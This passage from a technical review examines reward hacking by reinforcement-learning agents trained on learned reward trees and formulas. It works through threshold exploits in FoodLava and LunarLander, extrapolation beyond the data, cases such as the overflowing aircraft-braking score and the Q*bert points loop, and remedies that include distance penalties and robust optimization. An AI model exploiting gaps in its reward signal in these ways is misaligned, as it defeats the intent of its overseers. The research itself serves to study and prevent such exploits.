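The crudest of these exploits involved the leaf that covered the upper third. Agents collected its reward without reaching the food because the tree was missing a boundary, rather than slightly misplacing one. Bewley and Lecue suggest that most recorded agents that reached the upper third also went on to the food. Their method spreads credit evenly over an episode, so it couldn't separate the last part of the trip, which mattered, from the rest. RoboCar's tree went wrong in a similar way.

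For the third row, Bewley and Lecue give the exact thresholds from one randomly chosen run out of five. The leaf with the highest reward starts at a horizontal position of 7.95 and a vertical position of 8.06, so it includes a strip 0.05 wide where the agent should get no reward. The agent did not settle in this strip, and its occasional failures came from getting stuck in a different leaf. As on the track, a strip much narrower than the agent's own imprecision probably does little harm. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained these agents, also gives a bonus for varied actions, which makes it hard for the agent to stay in such a narrow strip.

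The tree in that run froze after episode 100 and the agent then trained on it for 300 episodes, as in the first human run, so freezing early can't fully explain why the human run failed. The program's answers followed the gold reward exactly, while a person watching two videos may not notice that a dot has stopped slightly short of a line.

### LunarLander: low height at any speed

The other environment with live human feedback was a version of LunarLander in which every episode lasts 300 steps, even if the craft lands or crashes earlier. A craft that has landed therefore keeps receiving the reward of its leaf. This removes the incentive to hover that a tree can create when landing ends the episode.

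In the first run, which produced the tree that rewarded low height at any speed, Bewley and Lecue froze the tree after 100 episodes and trained the agent for another 100. As in FoodLava, the agent's return on the tree was high while its gold return declined after the freeze, because the agent came down fast and crashed.

The tree rewarded the crash instead of penalizing it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a craft that falls freely reaches the low leaf after 60 steps and one that brakes reaches it after 120. If the leaf gives a reward of 1 per step, the first craft collects 240 over the episode and the second 180. Falling faster is therefore the better policy under this tree, just as stopping at 7.5 is on the track.

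The gold reward makes this flaw especially harmful. Apart from the rewards for landing and crashing, it consists of changes in a score that falls as the craft's distance from the pad, speed and tilt increase. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one. A craft that stands still on the pad at the end has the same final score however fast it came down. Almost all of the difference in reward between a soft landing and a crash therefore comes from a single reward of +100 or −100, which depends on the simulated forces at impact.

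In the second run, they froze the tree after 190 episodes, by which time it penalized vertical velocities beyond −0.55. The agent slowed gradually as it approached the ground, and the simulation no longer counted its landings as crashes.

An agent can exploit the new threshold like any other, by descending at 0.54 without a penalty, but this speed was evidently low enough to be safe. A threshold on the safe side of the true boundary does no harm even when the agent goes right up to it.

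Not every oversized leaf leads to an exploit. The tree that Bewley and Lecue learned from their survey of 62 people gave high reward in a whole column above the landing pad, yet agents trained on it landed well, with gold returns only slightly below those of agents trained on a program's comparisons. This may be because staying up in the column takes constant thrust, while a craft on the ground collects the reward without effort, so the easiest place to stay in the leaf happened to be the right one. However, the column appears in a plot that averages over all the other features, so the tree may also have tested speed or angle.

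### Repair by later feedback

In both environments, the second run used the same number of comparisons as the first but spread them over more of the agent's training. Bewley and Lecue collect comparisons after every ten episodes, in batches that grow so that early and late episodes get equal attention. By episode 100, the first runs had used all 600 comparisons. The formula for batch sizes implies that the second runs had used about 66 in FoodLava and 165 in LunarLander by then, leaving most of their comparisons for later behaviour.

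The method directs this feedback towards exploits in two ways. Each comparison includes at least one of the ten latest episodes, so the person sees what the agent does now. The method is also more likely to select episodes with a high estimated return, and it adds two standard deviations to the estimate so that episodes with uncertain estimates come up more often. An episode to which the tree gives too much reward has a high estimate, so it is likely to be selected.

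Once an exploit appears in the data, a single episode can do a lot to remove it, and the longer the agent stays in the exploit, the more weight that episode has. Suppose three good episodes each pass through the margin around the food for 10 steps, and each step carries a credit of 0.05. The margin looks as valuable as the food. Then the agent stops in the margin for 150 steps, and the person's comparisons put that episode's return at 0. The average credit in the margin falls from 0.05 to (30 × 0.05)/180, or about 0.008.

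If the tree is already frozen, nobody compares the episodes that exploit it, so the margin keeps its reward. Bewley and Lecue therefore blame the failures on freezing the reward too early. In the second runs, gold return almost matched that of the agent trained directly on the gold reward and showed no sign of declining later.

However, the second runs gave the agents less time to find exploits in the frozen tree. The frozen phase shrank from 300 episodes to 100 in FoodLava, and from 100 to 10 in LunarLander. Since gold return had fallen only gradually in the first runs, ten episodes are too few to show that the new LunarLander tree is safe. One of the two researchers made the comparisons. There was only one run of each kind, and Bewley and Lecue chose the longer schedule after seeing the first runs fail. The runs show that later feedback can tighten a leaf, but they are weak evidence that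 the tightened leaf would withstand long training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* builds the same idea into its training loss. When the original reward ranks a pair of episodes correctly, the loss discourages any change to the reward along them. When the ranking is wrong, either raising the reward for the better episode or lowering it for the worse one could reduce the loss, and the method favours lowering. This suits rewards that are too high, which is the problem with an oversized leaf. But the correction is itself a neural network, so adding it to a tree would make the combined reward hard to read. To keep the tree readable, an engineer would have to split the leaf and lower the reward in the exploited part.

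### Chase: one sharp limit and one vague one

The Chase task of Bewley and colleagues contains two thresholds that a tree learned with very different success. An agent pursues another aircraft for 20 steps, and the gold reward at each step is

$$-\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{line-of-sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\big),$$

where the last bracket is 1 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. The best tree learned the altitude limit of 50. Its agent flew just above the limit and broke it in only 8 of 500 test flights.

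In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) call this limit the most safety-critical aspect of the task. The tree learned it even though only four of the 200 flights in its training data entered the low-altitude leaf that they examine, for 30 time steps in total. Those four flights were compared 49 times with flights that had visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and the program preferred the flight that stayed out of the low leaf every time. A penalty of 100 per step is large enough to decide most comparisons by itself.

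The threshold mechanism predicts that the agent will fly just above 50, but this is not an exploit, because the gold reward has no penalty there either. The eight violations aren't exploits if the tree penalized them too, as it did in the low flight that Bewley and colleagues trace step by step. They may be planning errors, since the agent plans with a learned model of the aircraft's motion.

If the tree had put the altitude limit slightly lower, at 45, an agent flying the same way, just above 45, would have lost 100 points at every step. The trees that Bewley and colleagues grew with the CART rule do not seem to have learned the limit precisely.

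Even the best tree may group states that deserve very different rewards. Bewley and colleagues point out a leaf in which most states deserve a high reward but a few deserve a very low one, and suggest that a further split at an altitude of 50 might have separated them. An agent in that leaf might be able to fly too low without losing any of the tree's reward. None of their results show an agent doing this deliberately.

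The tree's limit on distance is vague, because the ideal distance is 20 but the lowest distance threshold is 43.3. Below that threshold, distance doesn't affect the tree's reward, although an agent that stays at 43 gets 23 points less gold reward per step than one at 20. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few comparisons to make this distinction. Each extra unit of distance lowers the gold reward by only 1 point, so it seldom decides which of two flights is better, and an episode of 20 steps leaves little time for close pursuit.

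The specification is coarse here, but there is no evidence that the agent exploited it. The tree also penalizes moving away from the other aircraft, which may have given the agent some guidance where the distance tests gave none. An agent with more time, or with a reason to save fuel, could still settle at a distance of 43 without reducing its reward from the tree.

### Whether a network would have avoided these exploits

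Bewley and Lecue didn't train any reward networks, so their results can't show that the exploits in FoodLava and LunarLander are specific to trees. A network might well have made the same mistakes. If every recorded agent that reaches the margin goes on to the food, comparisons of whole episodes contain little information about whether the margin or the food should be rewarded. If nobody has yet compared a fast descent with a slow one, the comparisons provide no more basis for penalizing speed in a network than in a tree.

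A network's output usually varies within the region that a tree would treat as one leaf. This variation can lead an agent out of the margin and into the food, or further from the food. The direction depends on what the network has learned in that region, and it is largely arbitrary where the comparisons don't constrain the output.

The Chase results offer a more direct comparison, because Bewley and colleagues trained networks by the same procedure. Flights by the agent with the best network were almost indistinguishable from those of the agent with the gold reward, which suggests the network handled both altitude and distance well. But Bewley and colleagues report no count of altitude violations for the network. The network also learned from different flights than the tree did, because each reward model was trained on the flights of the agent it guided.

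Kalra and Brown trained a tree and a network on the same comparisons. In CartPole, both missed the limit on the cart's position, so replacing a tree with a network does not supply a boundary that the data lack. That experiment concerns a missing threshold rather than a misplaced one. To isolate the effect of the tree's thresholds, a researcher could fit a network to the 600 comparisons from the first FoodLava run, freeze it, train new agents on each model's reward, and count how many stop short of the food.

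## Rewards outside the data

Threshold exploits occur in the gaps between recorded states, so the data limit how far a threshold can be misplaced. Beyond the last recorded state, the data set no such limit, and the reward depends mostly on the kind of function the engineer chose. A tree applies its outermost leaf to every state further out, many formulas keep growing, and common neural networks tend to extrapolate linearly.

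### The track beyond the goal

On the one-dimensional track, the samples end at x = 10. Suppose the track runs to x = 30 and the gold reward is 0 everywhere past x = 10. The table compares several rewards past x = 10. Both networks in the table match the gold reward between x = 8 and x = 10 and differ only in their slopes beyond that, which are made up for illustration.

| Reward | x = 10 | x = 20 | x = 30 |
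|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree with two leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.109x − 0.273 | 0.82 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.0097 · x · x | 0.97 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Network with a final slope of 0.02 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Network with a final slope of −0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Now suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent moves at most one unit per step.

| Behaviour | Return on the tree | Return on the line | Gold return |
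|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to 10 and stay | 93 | 76.9 | 93 |
| Walk to 30 and stay | 93 | 252.5 | 3 |

Stopping and overshooting have the same return under the tree, so the agent chooses between them by chance, and a small travel penalty would be enough to prevent overshooting. Under the line, overshooting increases the return. Each further unit travelled adds 0.109 to the reward of every remaining step, so the agent keeps going even with a penalty of 0.1 per unit.

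To the left of the start, the line is safer than the tree. At x = −10, the line gives a reward of −1.4, which discourages the agent from moving that way, while the tree gives 0.

### Open leaves and leaf 13

Each leaf covers a box in feature space, and the box has a limit on a given side only if a test on the path to the leaf sets one. With 30 features, a box has 60 sides. The 17-leaf Chase tree contains 16 tests, so each leaf is open on at least 44 sides. Many of these open sides are harmless because the feature has a limited range, as an angle does, but a distance can keep growing.

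A tree can't give a reward higher than any in its training data, however far the agent goes. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) describes the same limit as a weakness of forests, which average many trees. A forest that forecasts corn yields cannot predict a yield outside the range of its training data, even in an unusually hot and dry year. For a reward, the limit is useful because it caps what the agent can gain by overshooting. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) discusses trees with a linear function in each leaf as a way around the limit, but a reward tree of that kind could reward overshooting, as a straight line does.

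An open leaf can be based on very little data. Leaf 13 of the Chase tree contains only one of about 4,000 recorded time steps. It gives a high reward at distances above 73, although the ideal distance is 20. In this leaf, the gold reward subtracts at least 53 points per step for distance alone. At a distance of 200 it would subtract 180, but the tree would give the same reward if the aircraft still passed the other tests on the path.

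Bewley and colleagues report no agent that exploited leaf 13. They suggest the leaf may come from a poor choice of split. The planner may have had little reason to reach it, since it plans only ten steps ahead and the tree penalizes moving away from the other aircraft. It is unknown whether an agent trained for longer would have found the leaf.

### Formulas that fit for the wrong reason

A formula can fit its training data closely and still be wrong outside their range. In *Is the Machine Smarter than the Theorist* (2022), physicists used PySR to search for a known formula from particle physics. They compared four of the results, all of which fitted reasonably well inside the training range. Outside it, only the two correct formulas, with complexities of 13 and 15, stayed accurate. The shorter one was more accurate there, although the two were about equally accurate inside the range. *Complex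 Equation Learner* (2026) treats a low error outside the training range as a sign that the search has found the true formula.

A formula fitted to a reward network is less likely to pass such a test, because the network's outputs may not follow any short formula.

Keeping formulas short helps them extrapolate to some extent. *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (2023) tested formulas on inputs at up to 16 times the scale of the training inputs. Formulas found without a penalty on complexity fitted the training data best but did worse than others at more than 8 times the scale. A very strong penalty led to formulas that fitted poorly.

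For rewards, a penalty on length can also make matters worse, because a reward that falls off outside the goal needs extra terms. On the track, one such formula is

$$\frac{1}{1+(x-9)^4}.$$

A nine-node formula has a mean squared error of 0.046 on the eleven samples, compared with 0.057 for the five-node formula 0.0097 · x · x. But the search adds a penalty of 0.01 per node, so it ranks the shorter formula higher. At x = 30, the shorter formula gives 8.7 and the longer one gives 0.000005.

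Ratios can go wrong much closer to the data. The formula 1/(12 − x) is at most 0.5 for x up to 10 but reaches 100 at x = 11.99.

### Reward networks continue in a straight line

The surrogate's behaviour outside the data matters only in comparison with that of the network it replaces. Many reward networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and the input itself when it is positive. With one layer of such units and one input, the network computes

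$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i).$$

Each unit switches on or off at a single value of $x$. Beyond the last of these values, every unit either stays off or adds a constant slope $a_i w_i$, so the network's output is a straight line.

This argument shows only that the network's output eventually becomes a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove how quickly this happens. Along a ray from the origin in direction $v$, the slope of the output at distance $t$ differs from a constant $\beta_v$ by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on squared error by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the output along such rays,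 starting almost as soon as the rays left the data.

Reward networks usually learn from comparisons rather than by minimizing squared error, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The simpler argument still applies because it depends only on how the network is built.

Extending the reward in a straight line beyond the data is correct if the gold reward is linear, but even then the data must cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one feature never varied during training, or when some features took only negative values. Recordings of a skilled agent may well have such gaps, because a skilled agent keeps some features almost constant. The Feeding network's reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, as it would under a straight-line extension.

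Networks with other kinds of unit behave differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the function $x^2$ between −3 and 3, where its value never exceeds 9. Outside that interval, the output of a network of sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Each sigmoid unit has a bounded output, but this doesn't keep the network's output within the range of its data. The outputs of networks of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, grew without limit in both directions in 14 of 15 runs.

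*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports instead that predictions far from the data often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings. They expect predictions to grow without limit in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, and to drift towards a constant in networks with many inputs. Reward networks for simple control tasks mostly resemble the first kind. It's also unclear which constant a network trained on comparisons would drift to, because only differences in reward affect its loss.

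An engineer therefore can't fix a surrogate by using the network to label positions outside the data. Suppose the engineer labels every whole-number position from 11 to 30 with the network whose final slope is 0.02. A three-leaf tree fitted to all the labels has thresholds at 7.5 and 19.5. It gives a reward of about 1.08 between the thresholds and 1.30 above 19.5, so it rewards overshooting, which the original tree neither rewarded nor penalized.

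### Programs and their default branches

A program's reward outside the data depends on which branch runs, and someone has to decide what that branch returns. Reward machines, which are small programs that move between internal states as a task progresses and give a reward at each move, make this decision explicit. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), the program gives a fixed reward, such as 0, whenever none of its rules applies. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) instead requires that some rule apply to every possible input.

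A default reward of 0 is cautious only if familiar states earn more. If the agent loses 1 point on every ordinary step until it finishes the task, an unforeseen state with a reward of 0 is the best place to wait. Krug and Neider's completeness requirement has a similar limitation, because it ensures that every input gets a reward but not that the reward is sensible.

A term that grows very large inside a program may not make the program's output large. The PixelCopter function found by Sheikh and colleagues divides 1 by a hundredth of the craft's position, which gives 10,000 when the position is 0.01. But the last line returns the smaller of two values, one of which is a tenth of the number that encodes the agent's action, so the reward can't exceed that tenth. An engineer who checks a program for unlimited rewards has to trace each growing term to the final line.

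### What agents have done in practice

No published control experiment appears to show an agent exploiting a fitted tree or formula outside the data it was fitted to. The argument for this risk relies on the mathematics and on related observations, mostly of hand-written scores.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many of these. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to find a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low forces on the aircraft and its pilot. The search almost immediately found controllers with nearly perfect scores. These controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed, and the program sometimes recorded them as zero. In the Atari game Q*bert, an agent found a sequence of moves after which the game kept awarding points without advancing to the next level. This raised the record from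 around 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's counter only goes up to 99,999.

In another case from the collection, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search looked for low-energy arrangements. It put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy because nobody had expected to use it there. This was a design problem rather than a control task, but it is the clearest example of an optimizer leaving the range in which a formula holds.

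Laidlaw and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control. Agents that optimized a hand-written proxy without any safeguard earned less gold reward than an ordinary policy. These proxies were not fitted to data, but they lost their correlation with the gold reward away from familiar behaviour, as one would expect a fitted formula to do.

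*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) plants the exploit deliberately. In one task, an agent first learns to push a box upwards in a safe environment. The full environment has a cell at the bottom that wrongly gives 5 points each time the agent presses it, and an agent that maximizes reward presses it repeatedly while the box moves the wrong way. The experiment shows that agents use such a bonus when it exists, but it can't show how often fitting a surrogate would create one.

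For trees, the closest result is the failure of the CartPole agents that started at the edge of the permitted range. But the researchers had placed them there, so the agents did not have to find the flaw themselves.

### Limiting the reward outside the data

Clipping the reward limits how much an agent can get in an unfamiliar state, but the agent may still prefer that state to familiar ones. If the engineer clips the line in the track example at 1, the reward stops rising at x = 11.7, but the agent still overshoots because 1 is more than the 0.82 it gets at x = 10. If the engineer instead clips the input, so that the formula treats every position beyond 10 as 10, the reward stays at 0.82 from there on. The agent then has no reason to overshoot, but it also has no reason to come back if it does, and it gets no extra reward for real improvements beyond the best recorded state.

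The reward has to fall to discourage overshooting. One simple rule sets the reward to 0 whenever any feature is outside its recorded range, which keeps an agent trained on either the tree or the line from settling past x = 10. If the recordings come from agents that perform poorly, the best behaviour may lie outside their range, and the rule would then give it no reward. The rule also checks each feature separately, so it misses strange combinations of ordinary values, such as a lander high in the air with both legs on the ground.

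Ending the episode when the agent leaves the data works only if staying gives a higher return than leaving. Under the original line, an agent that walks to x = 10 and stays there has a return of 76.9, so it has good reason to stay. If the engineer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same behaviour has a return of −23.1. One step to the left of the start takes the agent outside the data and ends the episode with a return of only −1.4, so the agent leaves at once. Ending episodes early also prevents anyone from finding out what the agent would have done outside the data, or whether it would have been harmful.

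For leaves like leaf 13, an engineer can subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of samples grows, such as $c/\sqrt{n}$ for a leaf with $n$ samples. A leaf with one sample loses the full $c$, and one with 100 samples loses a tenth of it. The penalty also lowers the reward for rare events that deserve a high one, such as touching down. It doesn't prevent overshooting on the track, because it lowers the upper leaf's reward by the same amount at x = 9 and x = 30.

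A penalty on distance from the data does distinguish those two positions. Engineers already use such penalties when they search a tree model for the input with the best predicted outcome, which has much the same problem. *ENTMOOT* (2020) measures the distance to the nearest data point. The review *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) also describes penalties on the distance to a subspace that contains the data. *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded* (2018) uses a subspace penalty and warns that it may work less well if the data form clusters, because parts of the subspace are then far from any observation.

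On the track, suppose the agent loses 0.2 per step for each unit of distance from the nearest sample. The line's reward is then −1.0 at x = 30 and peaks at x = 10, where the agent should stop. The penalty also removes the tree's threshold exploit. The reward at 7.5 drops to 0.9 while the reward at 8 stays at 1, so an agent that loses 0.1 per unit travelled now goes on to 8. But the penalty is too weak for 0.0097 · x · x, which still gives 4.7 at x = 30, because the square grows faster than a penalty proportional to distance.

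The penalty should measure a state's distance from the states that people compared, not from every state that the network labelled. Otherwise it would not penalize states where the network only guessed the reward. The distance also depends on how the engineer scales the features. The tree and penalty together are much harder to read than the tree alone, since a reader would have to know where all the data lie.

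Formulas allow a more direct remedy. In *Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2019) steer the search towards formulas with chosen leading powers, which determine how a formula behaves near zero and towards infinity. For a reward with one input, an engineer could require a negative power at infinity, so that the reward fades to zero far away. The engineer would need to know that the reward should fade, and the constraint may reduce accuracy. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), the constrained formulas met their shape constraints but had higher errors on both the training and the test data.

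### Keeping the policy near the data

An engineer can also leave the surrogate as it is and restrict the policy. The occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues does this by making it costly for the agent to spend its time differently from a reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the policy against the worst gold reward that would still have a given correlation $r$ with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They prove that the policy's improvement in gold reward per step is at least

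$$rE - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2},$$

where $E$ is its improvement on the proxy and $\chi^2$ the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The improvements are in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and $E$ is 2. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the gold reward improves by at least 1.0. If $\chi^2$ is 20, the bound is −0.8, so the same improvement on the proxy could hide a loss.

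The bound does not cover a policy that enters states the reference policy never visits, because the gold reward in those states could be arbitrarily low. In five test environments, this method had better worst-case returns than the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. However, the engineer has to choose $r$ without seeing the gold reward, and a cautious choice keeps the policy close to the reference even where the surrogate is accurate.

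*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the world the designer had in mind. In its example, a robot's reward is written for a world of grass and dirt, but the robot then works in a world that also contains lava. The reward doesn't cover lava, so it is consistent with many intentions, including some under which lava is terrible. A robot that plans for the bad possibilities avoids the lava, even when its inputs include no feature that identifies lava. A tree or formula could be read in the same way, as reliable only for states like those in its data. An agent that plans for the bad possibilities would then avoid harmless new states along with dangerous ones, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them.
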